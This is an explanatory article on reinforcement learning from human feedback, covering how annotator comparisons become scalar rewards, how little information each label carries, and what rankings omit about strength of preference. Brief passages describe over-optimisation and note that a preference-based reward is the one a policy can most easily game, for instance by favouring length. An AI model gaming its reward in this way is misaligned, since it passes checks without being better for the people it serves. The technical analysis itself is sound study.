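# What scalar rewards and annotator rankings leave out when language models are trained on human judgement

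## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model first learns to predict text from a very large amount of writing, which gives it wide knowledge but no settled habit of answering questions well. Its developers then ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences by giving each answer a score, and adjust the language model until its answers score highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the method on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to give. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with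 human feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

Someone who reads two answers carefully learns a good deal about both, but the training data usually record only which one they preferred. This section follows a single judgement from the reader's screen to the finished model to show what is lost and at which step.

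### What the click records

Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue. Answer A correctly explains how air scatters light, but it is dry and twice as long as necessary. Answer B is short and friendly, but it falsely states that the sky takes its colour from the sea. An annotator, a person whom a developer pays or asks to judge model outputs, notices all of this. The annotator finds B more pleasant to read but clicks "A is better" because of B's one false claim.

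The database now holds the prompt, the two answers and a mark in favour of A, a label known as a pairwise comparison. It does not show that the false claim decided the choice, that B would have won without it, or that A was tedious. An annotator who likes long answers would have left the same record, as would one who saw no difference but had to choose. Christiano and colleagues stored each judgement as two clips of behaviour and a pair of weights, with all the weight on the preferred clip, or half on each if the person found them equal. They stored nothing if the person could not compare the clips.

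Some interfaces also collect ratings, which score one response on its own, or rankings, which put k responses in order from best to worst. The roughly forty contractors who worked on InstructGPT rated each output from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made something up or gave harmful advice, and then ranked four to nine outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of k responses contains k(k−1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Ouyang and colleagues trained only on those pairs and used the ratings and yes-or-no answers to evaluate finished models. The interface encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, but the training code dropped them.

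Information is therefore lost at two points. Annotators have no way to enter some of it, and the training objective ignores some of what they do enter. The second loss is easier to repair because the data already exist.

### From choices to scores

The reward model turns comparisons into numbers. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which would predict the next word, with one that outputs a scalar reward: a single number for how good a whole response is. Nobody has ever observed this number, so training needs an assumption that ties it to clicks. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. For a prompt x and responses A and B with rewards r(x, A) and r(x, B),

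P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 between the rewards means an even chance, a gap of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Chess ratings work in much the same way. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average, over all recorded pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

If the model gives both sky answers the same reward, the loss on that pair is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 when A's reward is higher by 2 and rises to 2.13 when B's is higher by 2. Each training step raises the preferred answer's reward relative to the other's, with the strongest push on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

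These formulas use only the difference between two rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would leave all the predictions unchanged, which is why Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say that pairwise data can identify only reward differences. The zero point is a convention. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that answers written by their annotators averaged 0.

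The model infers how much better one answer is from how often annotators go against the majority. If a hundred people judge the sky answers and 88 choose A, the fitted gap is 2. When each pair is judged only once, the model has to infer the gap from patterns across similar pairs. The fitted gap also depends on choice sharpness (β), or how consistently annotators choose the answer they value more. The chance of choosing A is σ(β(u_A − u_B)), where u is what each answer is really worth to the annotator. The comparisons reveal only the product of β and the difference in u, so careful annotators facing a small difference can produce the same data as careless ones facing a large difference. The standard formula also assumes, as Liu and colleagues point out, that every annotator shares one preference mechanism. Even for robots, Christiano and colleagues modified the formula by adding a 10% chance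 that the person answers at random, since people go on making mistakes however far apart the options are.

The formula rests on an older decision to treat a preference as a reward. Reinforcement learning took much of its mathematics from control engineering, where the quantity to be minimised, such as energy use, is physical, stable and given in advance. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, argue that RLHF kept these optimisation methods but applied them to human preferences, which depend on context and change over time. The method can still work, as it did for InstructGPT, but the guarantees that hold for a fixed, known reward do not carry over to one fitted to preferences.

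### From scores to a changed model

The language model under training is the policy, a word from reinforcement learning that here means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training raises the policy's expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started from:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the KL weight λ sets how strongly training penalises that movement. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the policy would learn to produce answers that score well but read badly, a failure known as over-optimisation.

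This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution π* by multiplying each response's starting probability by exp(r/λ) and dividing by a constant Z, so that the probabilities sum to one. The objective then equals λ log Z − λ · KL(policy ‖ π*). Its first term does not depend on the policy, and its second is largest, at zero, when the policy equals π*. Hence

π*(y | x) ∝ starting policy(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ).

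Suppose the two sky answers are the only possible responses, the starting model gives each half the time, and the reward gap is 2. With λ = 1, the optimal policy gives answer A 88% of the time, which matches the share of annotators who chose it. With λ = 0.1, it gives answer B about once in 485 million tries. Weights this small are used in practice (Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02), although a real training run can stop well short of the optimum. The size of the reward gap has an exponential effect on the model's final behaviour, even though no annotator stated how large the gap was.

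*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that rearranges the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. The reward equals λ times the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can fit the language model directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy's probabilities still encode a scalar reward, and DPO relies on the same assumptions about how people choose.

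### Why comparisons and not ratings

In principle, ratings (cardinal feedback) show how far apart two answers are, while comparisons (ordinal feedback) show only their order. Developers chose comparisons anyway because people use them more consistently. Christiano and colleagues give this as their main motive. They found it much easier for people to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, though they report no figure for this. They also tested how well a model learns from each format, using a simulated judge that knew the true reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, where rewards vary widely in scale, and neither format consistently won on Atari. Because the judge made no errors, the test doesn't show how reliably people use either format.

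Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, tested the reliability of human judgements by having people judge how positive or negative 3,207 English terms are. With the same total number of annotations, picking the best and worst items from a small set gave significantly more reliable results than rating each item. They also list familiar problems with rating scales, including that some people keep to the middle and others want a point that the scale lacks.

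*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers the cleanest comparison of the two ways of collecting judgements, because the same fifteen experts both rated and compared the same 150 Chinese paintings. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, the experts' rankings scored 0.795 when they came from comparisons and 0.697 when they came from ratings. Agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. Ratings were useful for setting the scale, since two methods of turning comparisons into scores gave nearly identical results with a few agreed ratings as reference points and diverged without them. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), which included a human study of image captions, also found that people agreed more and worked faster when comparing than when rating.

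A second argument for comparisons is that an annotator's scale can drift, so that an answer that would have scored 5 in the morning scores 4 after a run of excellent answers. A comparison avoids this problem because the annotator applies one standard to both answers at the same moment. It doesn't help if the annotator's preferences change. Zhao and colleagues measured how scales differ between people, not how one person's scale drifts.

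Comparisons also differ from ratings in more than their level of noise. Bansal, Dang and Grover, in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), asked annotators to rate responses one at a time and also in pairs. Across 500 comparisons, the two methods disagreed on the order of the responses 58% of the time. They suggest that annotators attend to different qualities when they compare two answers directly. If so, comparisons are more consistent partly because they measure something different.

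### Collecting preferences in 2026

Comparisons remain the normal format. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, describes interfaces that let annotators mark answer A as much better than B, slightly better or tied. It notes that developers commonly reduce even an eight-point scale to a binary label before training. Lambert's *Lecture 8* reports that almost everyone trains on pairs marked "chosen" and "rejected" and keeps ratings separately. Companies also collect preferences from ordinary users by showing two answers at once or offering a thumbs-up button.

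Buying preference data is slow and expensive. A smaller contract costs about $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, with many of the early ones discarded. The answers should come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so old data become less useful and new data have to be collected. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data together with their collection methods. Outsiders can therefore seldom check what the annotators of a leading model saw or chose. The largest recent public sets come from the chip company NVIDIA. One of them, HelpSteer3, has about 40,000 pairs rated on a scale from −3 to 3, according to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025).

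Some developers keep the gradations. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a reward model to predict a helpfulness score for each response as well as the ranking between responses. The recipe in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses newly collected preference data and scores each response on several criteria, then takes the mean, so the policy still receives a single number.

Many teams avoid the expense of human annotation by using a language model as the judge. In the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), such a judge provides the scores for the part of the training labelled "human preference". This is cheap at any scale, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the judge may pass on its own biases. Its labels also have no more room for detail than the annotator clicks they replace.

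### Rewards that no person has to judge

A growing share of training uses no preferences. If a program can check an answer, by running tests on code or comparing a result with the known solution, the check can supply the reward. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using such checks because every prompt in the data allowed one. This avoided a reward model, whose noise could drown out the signal. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work. Rubrics, which are lists of criteria against which a grader marks each answer, fall between preferences and automatic checks. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-graded tasks as now a standard stage of training, and uses five sets of tasks built by experts. Human judgement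 still enters this kind of training, but earlier, when someone decides what the test should reward.

An automatic check also returns only a number, but the meaning of that number is fixed in advance. Preferences are still used where no check exists, as with tone, clarity, tact and the quality of a story. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, places RLHF last of eight stages for this reason, and also because a preference score is the reward that a policy can most easily game. The stage is still called RLHF, although the recipe involved no new human annotation. This stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%.

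Tasks like these have no test suite to supply the information that an annotator's click leaves out. An annotator may read for several minutes and then record only a single binary label. That label is the same whether they preferred one answer slightly or strongly. It also omits their reasons, so the reward model must infer whether answer A won for its accuracy or its length. When developers combine many people's labels into one score, the differences between those people look like noise.

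## How much information one label carries

Information theory measures how much information a message can carry. It sets a low limit on how much a reward model can learn from one preference label, however carefully the annotator read the responses. Researchers disagree about how much this limit matters.

### Counting bits

The unit is the bit: the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An outcome with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits, so unlikely outcomes carry more. Entropy is the average over all the possible outcomes:

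H = Σ p · log2(1/p).

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that entropy is also the shortest average code length needed to communicate the outcome.

If the reward model cannot predict which of the two answers about the sky the annotator will choose, each has probability 1/2 and the label carries 1 bit, the highest average possible for a choice between two options. If the model correctly gives A a 90% chance, a click on A carries 0.15 bits and a click on B carries 3.32. The annotator chooses B one time in ten, so the label carries 0.47 bits on average.

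Labels with more possible values have a higher ceiling, which they reach only if every value is equally likely.

| Label | Possible values | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 2 | 1 |
| A, B or a tie | 3 | 1.58 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 7 | 2.81 |
| Eight-point preference scale | 8 | 3 |
| Ranking of four responses | 24 | 4.58 |
| Ranking of nine responses | 362,880 | 18.47 |

The six comparisons in a ranking of four responses carry fewer than six bits in total, because some follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Reducing a preference on an eight-point scale to a binary label loses up to two of its three bits.

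The same arithmetic applies to rewards for reasoning. *STRIDE* (2026), which trains models on written comments about their reasoning steps, points out that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most 1 bit of guidance, and that solutions with quite different errors receive the same score. A written comment can carry much more information.

### What mistakes cost

Entropy measures how unpredictable a label is, but mistakes are unpredictable too. An annotator who flips a coin produces labels with a full bit of entropy and no information about the responses. The useful quantity is mutual information: how much the label reduces uncertainty about something else, in this case which response the annotator really prefers. If both orders are equally likely beforehand and the annotator errs with probability e, the label carries

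I = 1 − [e · log2(1/e) + (1 − e) · log2(1/(1 − e))].

A label that is wrong a quarter of the time carries only 0.19 bits about the true order, so it takes more than five of them to supply as much information as one perfect label.

Nobody can observe the true order, so error rates have to be estimated from indirect evidence, such as how often annotators agree. Two annotators who err independently with probability e agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so an error rate of 25% means 62.5% agreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The formula then gives error rates of 23% and 8%, at which a label carries 0.23 and 0.59 bits respectively. Agreement among the human annotators for *TaP* (2025), a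 system for generating preference data, was close to 80%.

This estimate treats every disagreement as a mistake, although two people can want different things. Asking the same person twice avoids that problem. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 judgements after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The formula gives about 0.38 bits for a "much better" label and 0.13 for a "slightly better" one. These figures are rough, since the sample is small and some people may have changed their minds. The paper then used only the 291 clear preferences out of 673 to train and test its reward model. If the estimates are right, the labels it left out, more than half of the total, carried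 less than a third of the information.

Collecting several labels for each pair recovers some of the information lost to annotators' mistakes. If three annotators are each wrong a quarter of the time, the majority vote is correct 84% of the time and carries 0.37 bits. Recording whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1 raises this to 0.45 bits. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

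### Why a reward model adds nothing to its labels

A trained reward model can give any response a score such as 1.7342. A computer may store that score in 32 bits, which makes it look much richer than a click. But the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, rules out any gain. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

The model's scores cannot contain more information about the annotators' judgements than the recorded labels do. The extra decimal places in the scores come from the model's calculations.

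A reward model is built on a language model that has already learned from a great deal of text in which people praise and criticise things. The inequality therefore limits only what the labels add, not everything the reward model has learned about human taste.

A reward model can score millions of responses that no annotator has seen. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million preference pairs and trained on 26 million of them. People took part only in the first stage, which produced about a million pairs, and language models supplied many of the labels even in that stage. Language models and reward models handled the rest. At one bit each, all 26 million labels would fit into 3.25 megabytes.

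If a reward model can only lose information from the comparisons, training directly on them, as DPO does, should work at least as well. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, where optimisation is exact and the policy and reward model can represent the same reward functions. The paper also compares the routes on a summarisation task, using the same starting model, human comparisons and optimiser. The direct route trained the policy on the human comparisons. In the other route, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair.

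Training through the reward model worked better. It even improved a policy that had already trained on the human comparisons, without any new human labels. Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a limited set of comparisons is enough to learn to judge well but not to write well. Computation can then be used to search for summaries that the reward model scores highly. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. They also found that several rival explanations couldn't fully account for the result, but they don't regard their own as proved.

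The result is consistent with the theorem, which ignores limits on computing power. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games without learning from human games. The games' rules and the learning algorithm are short, so by Shannon's measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information by what an observer with limited computing power can predict. Computation can increase this quantity. A reward model can likewise make the information in its labels easier to use without adding any human judgement.

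### How little the model has to store

If reinforcement learning supplies few bits, a small change to the model should be enough to hold them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this testable. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains only a correction,

W′ = W + γBA,

where B and A are thin matrices and γ is a constant. The rank, the dimension that B and A share, determines how many numbers training can change.

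*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, derives the number of bits from how policy-gradient training works. The model writes a response, and training makes that response more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. Because the model wrote the response itself, only the advantage provides new information about what earns reward. The information from one attempt therefore cannot exceed the entropy of the advantage, which is O(1) bits, meaning that it does not grow with the length of the response or the size of the model. In supervised training, where the model learns to imitate a given text, the information grows with the number of tokens (words or pieces of words).

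The company's run on MATH, a set of competition problems, used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that is about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 5.3 million attempts, which is 5.3 million bits at the same rate. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model in the MATH run has about 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter should be able to store about 6 million bits, enough for either run.

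The results in mathematics were consistent with this. Rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, on MATH and on an easier set of school problems. In supervised training, low-rank adapters fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity, as expected from the bit count. Thinking Machines also expects a low-rank adapter to reproduce DeepSeek's result but did not test this. It notes that one bit per attempt is an upper bound and may apply only to policy-gradient methods.

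*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went much further. Its method, TinyLoRA, fixes nearly all of the correction in advance and trains only a handful of numbers, which several layers can share. With 13 trained parameters, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and with 120 it reached 95%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

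The final update consisted of thirteen 16-bit parameters, which can hold at most 208 bits. The model made 90,000 attempts during training (7,500 problems, with four attempts at each in each of three passes). At one bit per attempt, the rewards could carry at most 90,000 bits, so the update held less than 0.25% of that maximum.

Morris and colleagues explain the contrast by counting the information in the rewards for each prompt. If the model makes k attempts and the reward has entropy H(R), the rewards carry at most k · H(R) bits. For four attempts, that limit is 3.2 bits at a 76% success rate and 1.1 bits at 95%. Almost everything else in the attempts is noise, but the reward helps training separate the useful signal from it. Features unrelated to success vary between attempts and cancel out, while features that go with success accumulate. A worked solution has no reward to help separate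 them, so supervised training has to learn its incidental wording along with its method.

Part of the gap may come from the training text, because reinforcement learning used text the model had written and the supervised solutions came from elsewhere. Some of the 15-point gain may also reflect adjustment to the test format, since the untrained model scored 88% on GSM8K in a second set of experiments with different settings. In that second set, training 13 parameters raised the average over six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems during their original training.

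Morris and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned the mathematics and had to change only its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. If so, a few hundred bits are enough to bring out an existing ability, but that figure is little help in estimating how many are needed to acquire a new one.

### From checked answers to human labels

Both sets of experiments used rewards from automatic checks of the answer. A binary human label also carries at most one bit, and small updates can work with preference data too. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results than DPO with LoRA while training only 0.0151% of the parameters. However, Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found that full fine-tuning beat LoRA on a small model, about the size of GPT-2.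 This fits the finding by Morris and colleagues that larger models need smaller updates.

Other parts of the result apply less well to human labels, which are noisier than an exact-match check and reflect many qualities rather than one. Morris and colleagues say their findings may not extend to areas such as creative writing. In RLHF, the reward model's finely graded scores can give the policy more than one bit per attempt about the reward model, but all the scores together cannot carry more information about the annotators than the labels supplied.

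### The price of a bit

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses the same count to argue that reinforcement learning wastes computation. During pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, every token provides feedback. A token can carry up to 16 bits for a model that knows nothing, and about 3 bits for one that already predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens before it finds out whether it succeeded, and perhaps a million on a long task. It therefore receives less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token in the first case and less than a millionth in the second. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour than pre-training.

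A pass-or-fail result carries a full bit only when the pass rate, or how often the model succeeds, is 50%. At 1% or 99% it carries 0.08 bits. At one success in 100,000 it carries about 0.0002 bits, whereas showing the model the correct answer would provide 16.6. If each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes a similar amount of computation, a model that starts out weak will spend most of its training where rewards carry almost no information. A model that never succeeds learns nothing. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on pre-training to make success reasonably common, and on tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard.

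Ord checks the 3-bit figure against GPT-4, whose weights he estimates could hold about 3 bits for each token of its training data. That estimate assumes about 30 bits of storage per parameter. At the 2 bits per parameter that Thinking Machines cites, the weights could hold only about 0.2 bits per token. The gap would then be roughly 15 times smaller, but still very large for tasks that take a million tokens.

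With human comparisons, the annotator's time usually costs more than the model's text, but predictability matters in the same way. Labelling a pair whose winner the reward model can already predict is a poor use of that time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* therefore looked for new pairs that resembled the reward model's failures. It retrieved up to eight similar pairs for each one the model got wrong, and only one for a pair it got right with 95% confidence. This strategy has a limit, because a prediction of 50% may mean either that the model has something to learn or that annotators are indifferent, in which case more labels only add noise. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) makes the general point that data efficiency depends on what information a learner seeks and retains.

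### Whether the few bits are the right ones

Defenders of reinforcement learning accept the count but reply that it leaves out what the bits are about. Pre-training teaches a model to predict every token, including many that have no bearing on whether an answer is right, whereas a reward for success concerns only success. This would explain why reinforcement learning can improve a capable model within tens of steps. It would also explain why imitating the model's own successful answers tends to help less, even though that supplies far more bits per answer. The comparison with imitation is imperfect, because reinforcement learning also uses the failed answers, which imitation discards. The defenders concede that so few bits could not teach a language from scratch and can only redirect a model that is already close to what its developers want.

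Ord's view is close to this one. He stresses that his figures are upper limits and that some bits are more useful than others, since knowing whether a task succeeded nearly always helps and knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment seldom does. He predicts that the shortage of information will make progress narrow, with models improving greatly on the tasks they train on and less on others. The 13-parameter result supports the defenders on how much a model can improve at the kind of task it trains on, but it doesn't test whether the improvement extends to other kinds, because both the training and the benchmarks were mathematical.

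The defenders' reply assumes that the reward measures what developers actually want, which is a much safer assumption in mathematics than for human labels. Repeated sampling cancels out only features that are unrelated to the reward. If longer answers, like A in the sky example, win more often across the whole dataset, training will reinforce length just as it reinforces accuracy, and more labels of the same kind will strengthen the effect. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that training on preferences alone can leave a model significantly worse than the best achievable, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons.

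## Strength of preference and absolute quality, which a ranking leaves out

Rankings are ordinal feedback, so they leave out how strongly an annotator prefers one response to another, which cardinal feedback would show. An annotator who would score three responses 9, 8 and 1 gives the same ranking as one who would score them 9, 2 and 1. Neither the order nor the distances between responses show absolute quality, which is whether a response is good enough to use. An annotator can find one response much better than another and still think both are unacceptable.

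### Winning often and winning by a lot

Strength of preference matters whenever a model has to treat many questions alike. Suppose a model can answer in a brisk style that goes straight to the result or in a careful style that checks each step. The table gives each answer's utility, meaning how much it is really worth.

| Style | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
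| Brisk | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 |

The brisk style wins two of the three comparisons, but the careful style is worth more in total because it loses twice by 0.1 and wins once by 1. If the careful answers to the first two questions were worth only 0.1 each, the careful style's total would be 1.2 and the brisk style would be the right choice. The comparisons would have the same winners, so a method that relies on them alone must pick the same style in both situations and be wrong in one.

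Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method based only on comparisons can reliably produce the model a developer prefers. In their example, there are two models and two prompts, and each model is better on one prompt. One developer cares more about the first prompt and another about the second. Both would label every pair of responses identically, so any such method gives them the same model, and one developer gets the model they like less. Whitfill and Slocum also followed 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but on 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it began. Training improved results on some prompts at the expense of others, without any information about which mattered more.

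The size of the loss has a standard measure, distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility ÷ average utility obtained, in the worst case.

The worst case covers all utilities that fit the feedback, and a distortion of 1 means nothing is lost. Choosing the brisk style in the table gives a ratio of 2.8/2 = 1.4, but other utilities that fit the same comparisons would give higher ratios. As Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) explain in *Beyond the worst case*, Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006 to study elections, where voters rank the candidates but the aim is to maximise the voters' total benefit.

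### Questions as voters

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Eric Zhao, Jessica Dai and Pranjal Awasthi apply the concept of distortion to language models. They treat post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, as routing. The model has a fixed set of capabilities, such as answering directly or checking each step. It converts each question into an internal representation, which determines the capability it uses or the odds of using each one. Post-training can change the representations and the choice of capability, but it cannot add capabilities. Possible questions far outnumber representations, so the model must handle many questions in the same way.

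Training then resembles an election in which the questions are voters and the capabilities are candidates. Each question ranks the capabilities by how good an answer they would produce, and questions that share a representation form an electoral district. In this model, distortion remains even if all annotators have identical tastes, though disagreement among them can also cause it.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that for any starting model and any training method, some set of utilities makes the distortion at least a constant times √|S|. This holds even if the developer has unlimited computation and can request unlimited, error-free comparisons during training.

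An example with 100 capabilities shows how the proof works. The questions fall into ten groups, each with a different favourite capability, and the model cannot reliably tell the groups apart. Whatever the model learns from training on every comparison, under each representation it uses at least one of the ten favourites no more than a tenth of the time. The group with this neglected favourite could value it at nearly 1 and everything else at nearly 0, while all the other questions value every capability at about 0.01. These utilities fit all the comparisons, but the trained model's average utility is at most about 0.02. Always using the neglected capability would give about 0.11, nearly six times as much.

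### Why careful reasoning may suffer most

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi think that comparisons are especially likely to discourage backtracking, or stopping to check or redo earlier steps. They examined the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's answers to ten problems and found that the vast majority of its backtracking served no purpose. But a model cannot easily tell which of its steps are wrong, so it backtracks often as a precaution. Like the careful style in the table, backtracking makes most answers slightly worse and a few much better.

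To see how a typical annotator would treat backtracking, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash write ten answers to each of 100 questions, 50 from the MATH benchmark and 50 from LiveBench. They then paired the shortest correct answer that did not backtrack with the longest correct answer that did. A stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, served as the annotator. Under instructions modelled on those for InstructGPT, it chose the direct answer 78% of the time on MATH and 52% on LiveBench, and the backtracking answer 22% and 41% of the time. When the instructions simply asked which response was better, it chose the direct answer 94% and 70% of the time. When the researchers instead paired the shortest answer of each type, it still chose the direct one between 56% and 78% of the time.

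The experiment tests only half of the argument. Both answers in every pair were correct, so it could not show the benefit of backtracking. In ordinary preference data some direct answers would be wrong, and an annotator who noticed would choose the answer that corrected the error. The judge was also a language model, and the researchers did not train on its labels to see whether backtracking declined.

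### How far the worst case applies

The theorem shows that a bad set of utilities exists, but people's real utilities may not resemble it. In the proof, the utilities are chosen after training to exploit the trained model's weakest point. In the example above, the model's answer also makes almost no difference to utility on nine tenths of the questions.

Caragiannis and Fehrs study elections in which the value each voter places on each candidate is random and independent. If the values are spread evenly between two non-negative numbers, even a candidate chosen without looking at the votes provides at least half of the best achievable benefit on average. If nearly all values are 0 and a very few are 1, the average loss grows in proportion to the number of candidates under any voting rule. Relying on rankings therefore loses little benefit when the stakes are similar everywhere, but a great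 deal when a few cases matter far more than the rest. A model that handles both casual chat and medical emergencies is closer to the second case. In practice the values aren't independent, though, because a capability that helps with one proof probably helps with others.

The routing model is also a simplification. If training can teach a model to recognise which questions need care, the conflict disappears. In the table, using the brisk style for the first two questions and the careful style for the third gives a total of 3. The lower bound applies because the model cannot reliably make this distinction across a very large number of questions. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi acknowledge a lively debate about how post-training works, but they see growing agreement that it mostly reinforces existing capabilities.

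### Adding a few numbers

Some cardinal information can greatly reduce the loss. In *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019) consider an election organiser who has every voter's full ranking and can also ask how much each voter values particular candidates. The organiser asks what a voter's favourite is worth, then searches down the ranking for the last candidate worth at least a certain fraction of that. The organiser repeats the search for smaller fractions, treats the candidates between two such points as equally valuable, and elects the candidate with the highest estimated total. With m candidates, asking each voter a number of questions proportional to log² m keeps the distortion below a constant that does not depend on m.

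Zhao, Dai and Awasthi cite this result to argue that a small amount of cardinal data is enough. In their analogy, however, the voters are users' questions, so the method needs several ratings for every question as well as a full ranking of the capabilities. For 100 capabilities, log² m is about 44 in base 2, before any constant factor, which is fewer than 100 ratings but still a lot of work.

Fewer ratings may be enough if the worst case is rare. According to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to the number of candidates when each voter gives only one value. But Caragiannis and Fehrs show that one value per voter can keep the average loss bounded when every value is 0 or 1. Neither result covers what a developer would probably do, which is rate only a sample of answers and rely on a reward model to generalise.

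### Reading strength from mistakes

Comparisons can still reveal strength through the mistakes people make when two options are close. If an annotator with choice sharpness β compares the same pair many times and chooses A with probability p, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

u_A − u_B = (1/β) · log(p/(1 − p)).

With β = 10, the annotator prefers the brisk answer about 73% of the time on each of the first two questions in the table, and the careful answer more than 99.99% of the time on the third. The log-odds in favour of the brisk style are 1, 1 and −10, which add up to −8. Dividing by β gives −0.8, exactly the difference between the two totals. We can recover this difference because the annotator's choices are noisy; error-free comparisons would have hidden it.

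Real data seldom allow this calculation because, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair. Even repeated comparisons would measure large gaps poorly. On the third question, the annotator would choose the brisk answer only about once in 22,000 comparisons. A response that fixes an obvious spelling mistake and one that corrects dangerous medical advice would each beat the uncorrected version nearly every time, although the medical correction matters far more.

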